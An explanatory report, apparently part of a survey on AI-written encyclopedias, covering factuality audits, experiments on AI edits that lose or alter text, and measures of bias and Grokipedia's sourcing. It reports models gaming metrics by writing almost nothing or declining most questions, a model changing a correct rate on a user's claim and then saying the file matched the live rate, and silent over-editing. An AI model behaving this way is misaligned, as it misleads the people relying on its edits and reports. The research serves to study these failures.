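Each model that wrote at length included true but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the true rate of the original, untrained model fell from 35% to 28% on biographies and from 62% to 49% on other factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because the LLM that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. Two people audited 300 claims, and where they agreed, only 55% of the claims the LLM had labelled irrelevant were in fact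 irrelevant.

A model can also raise its score by writing almost nothing. One of the five methods, FAITH, produced biographies of about three words, with fewer than one claim each, and these had the highest average true rate, 37%. With another, KnowRL, the number of correct answers to 500 SimpleQA questions fell from nine to two, but the score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. This was because the scoring left out questions that the model declined, which had risen from 10% to 93%.

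The usual remedy combines precision with a measure of how much the response contains. An auditor chooses a target of K supported claims and defines recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It therefore penalises very short biographies, but the choice of K is arbitrary. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 5 to 29, the score for the same set of biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

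Even the list of claims varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists for fewer than half of them. A difference of a point or two between models' scores may therefore mean little unless the test covers many articles.

### How the choice of evidence changes the verdict

One example in the website paper by Saeed and Razniewski is GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. With Wikipedia as evidence, the judge found four of the article's ten claims supported and could not settle the other six. With the web pages as evidence, it found five of those six supported too, so the same article's true rate more than doubled.

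Amatya and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. They checked claims from nearly 500 biographies by web search, then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of claims rated true fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while nearly every claim supported by Wikipedia was also supported by the web. Two training methods that had scored below the original model now scored above it, so the choice of evidence affected the results more than the training did.

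A human audit of VeriScore suggests that such tests are more reliable when they accept a claim than when they reject one. Where the two people checking the claims reached the same verdict, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A low share of claims rated true may therefore partly reflect a poor search. The two people agreed on only 78% of claims, which limits how precise any such score can be. Both also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

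For an encyclopedia, an "insufficient" label is a reason to look further. Deleting every sentence with that label would have removed five well-supported statements from the article on the annual meeting.

### Figures for leading models

LLMpedia's main results come from a small model that could not search. Most published figures for stronger models with search come from the models' developers and concern chat answers, which are much shorter than encyclopedia articles.

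OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering real user requests, shows errors in 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 12.9% from the older GPT-4o. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 20.6% of GPT-4o's. For the later GPT-5.2, Aigazine reports errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The same comparison gives GPT-5 a claim error rate of 1.1%, not 4.5%, so the two tests evidently differed and their results do not form a trend.

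Elite Content Marketer reports that GPT-5.2 without browsing made errors in 3.1% of claims and 10.9% of responses. If the per-claim rates held for longer texts, an article with 100 claims would contain about three errors without browsing and about one at the 0.8% rate.

Error rates also vary by subject. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* compares seven models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of prompts. No model made errors in more than 5.9% of claims about general concepts, but the rates for biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

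A model's individual claims can become more accurate while the share of its answers containing an error barely falls. *GPT 5.5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4. Another newsletter writer, karozieminski, points out that the chance of a response containing any error fell by only 3%, because the newer model put more facts into each answer. This matters for encyclopedia drafts, which call for names and dates.

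OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. These conversations were unusually difficult, so the results do not give the error rate in normal use.

Other tests measure recall with short questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered partially, so a rate of 11% does not mean that 11% of all answers were wrong. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The published figures are enough to work out both percentages for two leading models.

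| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but guessed far more often when it lacked the answer. Carbon's behaviour is better for an encyclopedia, even though it would leave more gaps. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

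These rates depend on the questions as well as the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports rates of 3% to 4% for the smaller GPT-5 models on facts beyond their knowledge, compared with 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1. Applying the same formula to the SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 33%.

### What a count of claims leaves out

The revised footbridge paragraph shows what such an audit would miss. A judge with both sources could extract nine claims from it. The sources support five: the flood, the inquiry's finding, Pell's view, the flaws in the other bridge, and the reopening. They refute the opening date and do not settle the claims about the electric light, the public appeal and the eased flooding. The paragraph would have a true rate of 56% (five of nine claims) and a precision of 83% (five of the six settled claims).

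An audit examines only claims that are present, so the deleted penny toll affects neither figure. An editor could raise the true rate to 100% by deleting the four bad claims, without restoring the toll. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their method does not measure omission, completeness or neutrality.

Giving Pell's view too much weight would raise the score, since Pell's opinion and the flaws in the other bridge count as two supported claims. But an extractor that skips hedged statements would give no credit for the original sentence, in which the surveyor said only that the new span might ease flooding.

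The audit also does not check citations, so it cannot detect failed verification. The judge would mark the claim about electric light as unsettled without discovering that the book by Marsh does not exist. LLMpedia's articles contain no citations because the models were instructed to leave them out. An editor who wanted to use one of these articles on Wikipedia would have to find a source even for the claims the audit had labelled as supported.

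## Experiments on AI edits to existing text: lost and altered material

Audits that check a text's claims don't detect deletions. To measure losses, researchers have a model edit a known text and compare the result with the original. In the largest experiment of this kind, the best models of early 2026 had damaged a few per cent of a document after two edits and about a quarter after twenty.

### A test built on reversible edits

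Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran that experiment, DELEGATE-52, at Microsoft Research and describe it in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and fiction. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the tasks do not need.

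Grading an edit usually requires a correct version to compare it with, which someone has to write for each task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each instruction with its reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. Each step runs in a fresh session, so the model doesn't have the original accounts when it merges the files. If it does both steps perfectly, the final document is equivalent to the original, so any difference in content means the model has damaged the document.

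To compare the two documents, a program written for each field turns them into structured data. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not. The reconstruction score after k interactions is:

> RS@k = similarity between the original and the document after k/2 round trips

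An interaction is one edit, so a round trip takes two. The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips on each document, and these are the average scores of four of them, as percentages:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
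| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

GPT 4o is about 16 months older than GPT 5.4, so the scores improved quickly. Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 interactions was about half.

The stronger models reproduced the document almost perfectly in most round trips but lost a lot of it at once in a few, a pattern hidden by the smooth decline in the averages. Laban and colleagues define a severe failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip, and such failures explain about 80% of the total loss. Of the two versions of the survival arithmetic above, the one in which whole blocks disappear together is therefore closer to what happened. Because most of the loss is sudden, five clean edits from a model give a reviewer little reason to trust the sixth.

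Weaker models mostly deleted material, whereas the leading models did most of their damage by altering content so that it became wrong. Such alterations are arguably worse for an encyclopedia because they are harder to spot when comparing two versions. A missing paragraph appears as a block of removed text, but a changed figure in a reworded sentence is one small mark among many.

### From twenty unsupervised edits to one reviewed edit

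An editor who asks a chatbot to tidy an article makes one edit rather than twenty, and can read the result before saving it. The scores after two interactions, which cover two edits, come closest to this situation. Assuming both edits do equal damage, the three leading models kept about 97% to 98% of the content per edit, and about 3% to 7% of edits caused a severe failure. These figures are averages across 52 very different fields.

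 The models did better on program code than on ordinary prose, so the figures for an encyclopedia article could be lower.

The risk also depends on the type of edit. DELEGATE-52 excludes tasks that only add text, and many of its tasks reorganise a whole document. Reorganising was significantly harder than making local changes to wording, so a light copyedit should be safer than these averages suggest. However, longer documents lost more. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 97.3% of the content of 1,000-token documents and 90.1% of the content of 10,000-token documents. After twenty, it kept 91.4% and 59.9%. The heavily edited Wikipedia articles that Saeed and Razniewski sampled averaged 4,105 words, probably a little over 5,000 tokens.

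Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and adds that commercial systems can limit the damage with verification and specialised tools. The point about the experiment is fair, but Microsoft sells such systems and the note gives no figures for how much these measures help.

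The twenty-edit scores are still relevant to articles that many people edit with AI over several years. The damage slowed with repetition but did not stop. If every round trip had lowered GPT 5.4's score as much as the first did, it would have ended at about 56% instead of 71.5%. After 100 interactions, the score was below 60%.

In the main experiment, the models wrote out each revised document in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, which in principle let them change one passage and leave the rest alone. All four scored lower with the tools, by about six points on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them, and GPT 4.1 scored 40.4% with them and 49.5% without.

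This result is weak evidence about targeted edits, because the models often did not make any. GPT 4.1 wrote files out directly in 75% of cases and relied on code alone in 10%, while GPT 5.4 used the two methods almost equally often. With tools, the models also read two to five times as much input, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

### Results from newer systems

Tests of later models use different tasks from DELEGATE-52, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the tests show that models still damage text they were supposed to leave alone.

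Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three commercial assistants on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and documents. One was OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol. Their program checked that the requested change was present and that protected content was unchanged. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change, but eight of the files failed because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On 70 medium-difficulty tasks, it made all the requested changes in 49, and five of those 49 files failed the checks on protected content.

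No assistant passed every check even once on the 50 hardest tasks, which each involved three linked files. The checks are strict and sometimes require exact wording, and no independent reviewers judged the files, so some of the failures may be harmless.

In one of the medium tasks, the assistant WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the existing condition that the invoice had to be compliant. An error like this would be serious in a reference work, and someone who checked only the new deadline would miss it.

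The best results come from *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on 642 edits in Microsoft Word. An edit passes only if it makes the requested change correctly and leaves intact the surrounding content that the test covers.

| Editor | Single edits passed | Combined edits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
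| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| Three people, on average | 85.2% | 69.4% |

Opus 5 did slightly better than the human participants on single edits and much better on combined ones. However, most of these tasks involve lists, tables, charts and formatting, and the pass rate does not distinguish failing to make the requested edit from damaging other content. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately, which makes it more useful for studying losses. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents did substantially worse when tasks took more steps or required them to preserve a document's structure.

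A model can also damage correct text because a user tells it to. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which a user claims that an approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records give 0.92 as the approved rate, and only an outside feed could confirm a change. GPT-5.6 Sol had the file changed to 0.88 and told the user that it now matched the live rate. The paper classes 35% of this model's runs as destructive corrections. The scenarios were designed to induce errors, so ordinary requests should cause far fewer. Grokipedia faces a similar problem whenever a reader confidently proposes a false correction to Grok.

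### What happens when the instruction is to change very little

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

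The researchers measured the change in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models moved the essays further and nearly all in the same direction. The shift was largest when a model was asked to complete or expand an essay, but it was still considerable when the model was asked to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

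The models also changed the choice of words more than the students did. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and 1 means no words in common, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which distorted the meaning least, averaged 0.476, and many by GPT-5 mini scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

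While correcting a student's grammar, Claude Haiku reversed an argument about self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The comparison contained no grammatical error, but the model changed it to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready, although this no longer follows from the comparison.

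One such example does not show how often this happens. Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so a large shift does not measure how many facts were lost. The experts' comments could also have prompted some of the changes, since the models received them even when instructed to make minimal edits. The comments are unlikely to explain all of the changes, because the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more without them.

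The study's findings apply only partly to encyclopedias. All three models were small, inexpensive versions, and a student's opinion piece contains many personal phrases that an encyclopedia would not allow. But the lost "perhaps" and the reversed comparison would be errors in either kind of text.

### Facts that disappeared from rewritten news

Asking questions about a rewritten text tests more directly whether its facts survive. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used articles published from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, a news site run by the same foundation as Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, write multiple-choice questions about the articles and then rewrite the articles with the instruction "Revise the following news". Several models then answered more than 1,800 questions, given either the original article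 or a rewrite.

GPT-4o mini answered more than 93% of the questions correctly in most cases when given the full original article. Its accuracy changed little when it was given its own rewrites instead, but fell clearly with rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rewrites by the later Gemini 3 gave better results than Gemini 1.5's, so at least part of the problem came from the older model.

Huang and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly from the original article but not from the rewrite. In one article, President Macron of France questioned how Ukrainians were expected to protect the city of Kharkiv. The rewrite merged this into a phrase about statements from Macron and the United Kingdom, so a model could choose the wrong country when asked which one had raised the question. Other rewrites replaced key terms, introduced ambiguous abbreviations or added adjectives that changed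 the meaning.

In some tests the model first had to search a collection for relevant passages, so a small change in wording could lead to a wrong answer by stopping it from finding a fact that was still there. The test can also miss lost facts, because a model may already have the answer from its training or guess it from the options. With only about three questions per article, most details could disappear without affecting the score.

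### Proposing claims before changing the text

Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, tested a remedy for one common job, adding new information to an existing article. The name comes from software development, where a pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the program. The method has four steps:

1. A model breaks the article and the new sources into atomic claims.
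2. It marks each source claim as already covered, in conflict with the article, or absent from it.
3. It assigns the absent claims to sections and sets the conflicting ones aside for a person to decide.
4. It rewrites only the sections that receive new claims.

A reviewer then sees a list of the proposed claims alongside the usual comparison of old and new wording. For the footbridge article, the list would have shown the electric light and the public appeal as separate items, which an editor could have rejected before they became part of a smooth paragraph.

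Martin and Van Durme used the method to add material from other language editions to English Wikipedia articles. They compared it with two simpler methods that also work section by section. One rewrites each section using the source text, and the other using an unfiltered list of claims from the source.

| Result | From source text | From unfiltered claims | Knowledge Pull Request |
|---|---|---|---|
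| Existing claims retained | 94.6% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Source claims added | 71.6% | 78.6% | 89.1% |
| Claims in the new article that its sources support | 83.7% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| Separate changes to approve | 14.7 | 25.3 | 11.2 |
| Original wording left untouched | 96.9% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Length compared with the original | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

The method's main advantage is in the information it adds. All three methods retained almost the same share of existing claims, so filtering did little to prevent losses. About 5% of the existing claims appear to be missing or altered, even though the task was only to add information. Some of these may be measurement errors, since a model was used to check whether each claim was still present.

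In a second test, seven models answered questions about the content of the original English article. Their average accuracy was 92.0% with the original and 87.7% with the revised version. The drop could be due to lost facts, or to the length of the new article, which could make the same facts harder to find. On questions about the added material, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 69.2%.

The best evidence for changing sections instead of regenerating everything comes from a related test in which research reports were updated with new sources. One method discarded the old report and wrote a new one from all the sources. Only 37.3% of the old wording survived, and a reviewer would have had to approve 56 separate changes. With Knowledge Pull Requests, 96.3% of the wording survived and there were 20.5 changes on average. In a test where new documents appeared over time, the reports updated this way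 also contained 70.9% of the key facts from the earlier sources, against 47.5% for the regenerated reports. However, they had much more room for those facts, because they were 4.7 times as long as the old reports, while the regenerated reports were only 1.2 times as long.

An editor would have to check an average of about 1,300 new tokens per Wikipedia article, and an article that more than doubles in size can easily give too much space to whatever the other editions cover in detail. Every step also requires calls to a model, and Martin and Van Durme did not measure how much computing this takes. They also did not test the method with human reviewers, so it is unclear whether the list of claims helps people work faster or catch more errors.

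### Asking for smaller edits and training models to make them

The cheapest remedy is a clearer instruction. The best measurements come from computer code, where researchers can define the smallest correct edit in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. They measured over-editing as:

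> excess = share of the code that the model changed − share that the smallest fix changes

In one case where changing a single line was enough to pass all the tests, GPT-5.4 passed them by deleting five lines and adding 60.

Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, the excess nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request. More reasoning and larger models did not reliably reduce over-editing. An editor can add such a request to a prompt without harm, but the essay experiment shows that it may not prevent over-editing of prose.

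Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. After it was trained on examples of minimal repairs, 93% of its repairs passed for the types of error in the examples, but only 46% passed for new types. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and gets a reward for good ones, worked better. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failure. After this training, 78% of repairs of new error types passed with an average excess of 0.05, and the general coding score stayed about the same.

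This approach is harder to use for encyclopedias. Software tests can confirm that a short repair works, but there is no comparable test for whether an edited paragraph is clear, neutral and faithful to its sources. Grammar correction comes closest to having one, because people have marked the necessary corrections in large collections of sentences.

Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained the model Gemma 2 on such collections. They varied the share of already correct sentences, which teach the model to leave correct text unchanged. Precision here is the share of the model's changes that match the human corrections, and recall is the share of human corrections that the model makes.

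| Training sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| The original mixture, about a third correct | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| About 60% correct | 71.4% | 53.4% |

Adding correct sentences raised precision by almost 11 points and lowered recall by about five. For sourced text this is a good tradeoff, because missing a comma does much less harm than changing a claim. But even in the most cautious version, more than a quarter of the changes were ones the human correctors had not made. Some of those were probably valid, since Staruch and colleagues found errors in the human corrections.

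### An automatic check for lost content

None of these methods prevents every loss, so it makes sense to compare the old and new versions before anyone publishes the edit. A simple program can list the citations, numbers and names in each version and report any that are missing from the new one. The following example is invented, with letters for citations. The old text reads:

> The mill at Tarn Hollow employed 240 people in 1891 (C). Ada Brandt closed it in 1926 after a fire that the insurer called possibly deliberate (D). Most of the weavers found work in nearby towns (C). The council bought the building in 1988 for £60,000 (E).

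An editor asks a model to make it more concise:

> The mill at Tarn Hollow employed 240 people in 1891 (C). Its owner closed it in 1926 after a deliberate fire (D). The council bought the building in 1988 (C).

| Item | Old text | New text | Reported as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | C twice, D, E | C twice, D | E |
| Numbers | 240, 1891, 1926, 1988, 60,000 | 240, 1891, 1926, 1988 | 60,000 |
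| Names | Tarn Hollow, Ada Brandt | Tarn Hollow | Ada Brandt |

The program finds three real losses instantly, without a language model. The missing citation E also leads the reviewer to the last sentence, which now cites the wrong source.

The program misses the loss of the sentence about the weavers, which contained no name or number. Counting citations does not reveal the loss either, because the model moved C to the sentence about the council and the total stayed the same. The program also misses the change from "possibly deliberate" to "deliberate", which turns an insurer's suspicion into a fact. It would also miss two swapped dates, because both lists would be identical. A stricter program could record which citation follows each number, and would report that 1988 used to have E and now has C.

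Some warnings would also be false alarms. Replacing "Ada Brandt" with "Brandt" or "twelve" with "12" can trigger a warning, and correcting a wrong date always removes the old one. A warning should therefore prompt an editor to look at the passage, without blocking the edit.

A program has to compare meaning to detect that the weavers are missing. It can use a model to extract the atomic claims from the old text and look for each one in the new version, as Martin and Van Durme did to measure retention. This reverses the usual audit, which checks new text against old, and takes more computation than a simple comparison. The list of claims can also change from run to run, and an extractor that skips hedged statements would miss the insurer's suspicion.

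Exact comparison works best when someone has specified what must stay the same. On Wu and Wu's easy tasks, their checks accepted all 50 correct edits and rejected all 50 copies with one unrelated change added. A request to make a paragraph more concise does not tell a program what must stay the same, because it leaves the editor to judge what can be deleted.

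## Measurements of bias and undue weight

A draft can pass checks for false claims and lost content and still mislead readers, because neither check measures how much space each view gets. Weight is harder to measure than truth because it depends on the whole literature, and people first have to agree on which sources in it are reliable, whereas one good source may be enough to settle a claim.

### Nine sources against one

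Suppose ten reliable histories discuss why Skelwick, an invented port, lost its herring in the 1880s. Nine blame overfishing and one blames a change in the sea current. A model writes a 400-word account that gives each explanation 200 words.

| | Overfishing | Change in the current |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | 9 | 1 |
| Words in the draft | 200 | 200 |
| Words in strict proportion to the sources | 360 | 40 |
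| Words in the draft per source | about 22 | 200 |

If the draft contains twenty atomic claims, ten on each side, and the histories support them all, its true rate is 100% whether it spends 40 words on the current or 390. Yet a reader of the version split evenly between the two sides would conclude that historians are evenly divided.

Correcting the balance can make the draft score worse on other tests. Without new material on overfishing, an editor would have to cut the passage on the current to about 22 words to reduce it to a tenth of the text. That would remove most of the passage's ten accurate, sourced claims, and a program that checks for lost content would flag the cut as damage.

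Wikipedia's policy requires only rough proportion, so editors don't need to count words this strictly. A minority theory may need a few extra sentences to make sense. Length is also a crude measure, because an opening line such as "Historians disagree over why the herring vanished" suggests an even split before the article gives any detail.

The result also depends on who draws up the list of sources. Suppose somebody adds ten popular websites, eight of which blame the current. Nine of the twenty sources, or 45%, now support that view, and the half-and-half draft looks almost balanced. Or suppose six of the nine histories repeat the other three. Only four accounts are then independent, and a quarter of them support the minority view.

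### Which sources count

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list, called Perennial Sources, of 880 web domains whose reliability they have often debated. Its labels range from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, argues that Wikipedia accepts "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source and so becomes an extension of it (cited in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*). If editors excluded reliable conservative outlets, an article could match its permitted sources perfectly and still give a view too little room. But counting every outlet would let anyone make a view look prominent by repeating it on enough websites.

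DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, argues that Wikipedia's critics have moved from complaining about its rules to building a rival with its own rules, including "your own definition of what counts as a fact". A due-weight score calculated from one side's list of sources would then carry little authority with the other side.

The research comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia measured features related to weight, such as tone and the kinds of source cited. Unlike the herring example, it did not count the positions in the literature on each subject and compare them with the space they get in the article.

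### One model, three political personas

Saeed and Razniewski found that a text's slant can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. They told each of the three LLMpedia models to write as a neutral scientific author, a left-leaning one and a conservative one. The topics were the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and, as a politically neutral comparison, ancient Babylon. Each combination of model, persona and topic started from about 1,000 subjects, which gave some 27,000 articles in total.

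A program measured slant by counting words from 24 lists of politically or culturally loaded terms. It compared articles on the same 30 subjects in each combination. Of 648 comparisons, 37 showed a significant difference after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation used words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" more often than the conservative ones, by 5.6 uses per 1,000 content words. The conservative articles used more language about development. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona emphasised grassroots organisers more, and the conservative one emphasised established institutions more. The political differences disappeared in the articles on Babylon. Two further uncontroversial topics, quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*, produced only six significant differences.

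For the same model and topic, precision varied by at most 3.6 points between personas. The conservative and left-leaning histories of the same colony would therefore have scored about the same in an audit of their claims.

The word lists measure vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to weight. They also don't show which persona came closest to the literature, because an accurate history of colonial rule may well use the word "exploitation". The models were following an explicit instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far an ordinary draft would lean. But the experiment does show how easily a publisher could set the slant of a whole encyclopedia. The persona shaped the section headings and the choice of further subjects as well as the prose, and a reader who saw only the finished articles would see no sign of the instruction.

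### Can a model recognise biased wording?

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models on the narrower skill of spotting and correcting biased language. They chose wording partly because it can be judged without outside information, which is needed to judge weight. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, all long superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

The test used passages that Wikipedia editors had rewritten for neutrality between 2004 and 2019. Each model labelled 300 passages, half of them biased originals and half neutral rewrites, under six prompts. No combination of model and prompt was right more than 64% of the time, and the average was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving a model the text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference.

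Without examples to guide it, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of passages as biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labelled biased passages as neutral. The models flagged one passage because it contained the word "hypocrite", although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. An editor who deleted every word flagged in this way would remove properly attributed criticism and could leave the article less balanced.

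GPT-4 did better at rewriting passages that an editor had already identified as biased. Across 200 passages and four sets of instructions, it removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and it added more words than it deleted, while the editors did the opposite. Under the most restrictive instructions, 47% of its removals matched the editors', but it removed only 67% of the words they had removed.

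These scores count one editor's version as the only right answer, so they sometimes underrate the model's edits. One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", a stronger claim, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat", which is arguably closer to the policy.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without telling them which was which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral in about 70% of comparisons and more fluent in 57% to 65%, depending on the prompt. In a pilot study that allowed ties, participants rated 21% of pairs as equal but still preferred GPT-4's versions overall.

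Review by non-experts could therefore favour the heavier rewrite. The crowdworkers saw a short passage without its sources or the rest of the article, so they could judge its tone but not check its facts or proportions. They reported added information in 27% of GPT-4's versions under the simpler prompt and in 28% of the editors' versions, although GPT-4 added far more words. The two measures don't match exactly, since added words may carry no new information and the crowdworkers saw only versions written under an instruction to change little. Still, their approval is better evidence that a passage sounds neutral than that it follows Wikipedia's rules. They would probably have accepted the sentence about Pell in the footbridge example, because its tone is even.

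### The quality of Grokipedia's sources

In the largest comparison, Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles in the first days after its launch and matched them by title with Wikipedia articles. They checked the cited websites against Perennial Sources and against an independent set of scores, from 0 to 1, that combine several expert ratings of news sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
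|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an independent score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use Wikipedia's own source ratings. Its editors discourage sources that they have rated badly, so Wikipedia was almost certain to do better. Wikipedia also does better on the independent expert ratings, but the relative drop is smaller, at 22% compared with 39% for "generally reliable" sources. A critic of mainstream journalism might distrust those ratings too. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations in either encyclopedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

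Length explains part of the ninefold gap in blacklisted sources. Grokipedia had nearly twice as many citations in total, so each article had more chances to include a blacklisted one. But the blacklisted share of its citations was also 275% higher. On 2,056 controversial subjects, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source.

Poor sources can affect weight by determining which details enter an article. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations that users of X, Musk's social network, had with Grok and then shared. One user had asked for "some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok supplied it, labeling some of it solid and some speculative. The first section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article cites this conversation for a sentence about the aftermath of a food contamination scandal. Even if all such details were true, the article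 would include them because a user had asked for dirt.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also noticed that Grokipedia's articles on two politicians, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, gave controversies more prominence than Wikipedia's did, though they call this pattern anecdotal. A study by Hadad and colleagues of 395 article introductions, summarised by Vlahos and colleagues, found the opposite on US politics, where Grokipedia was more flattering and put less emphasis on conflict. Both findings could be true if the treatment depends on the politician.

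### Scholarship, journalism and other kinds of authority

A source's reliability is different from its type, since a newspaper report and a journal article can both support the same claim. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared the types of sources cited in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. In September 2026 they collected about 594,000 citations from 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, and used a model to sort the citations into eight categories.

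| Type of source | Share on Wikipedia | Share on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

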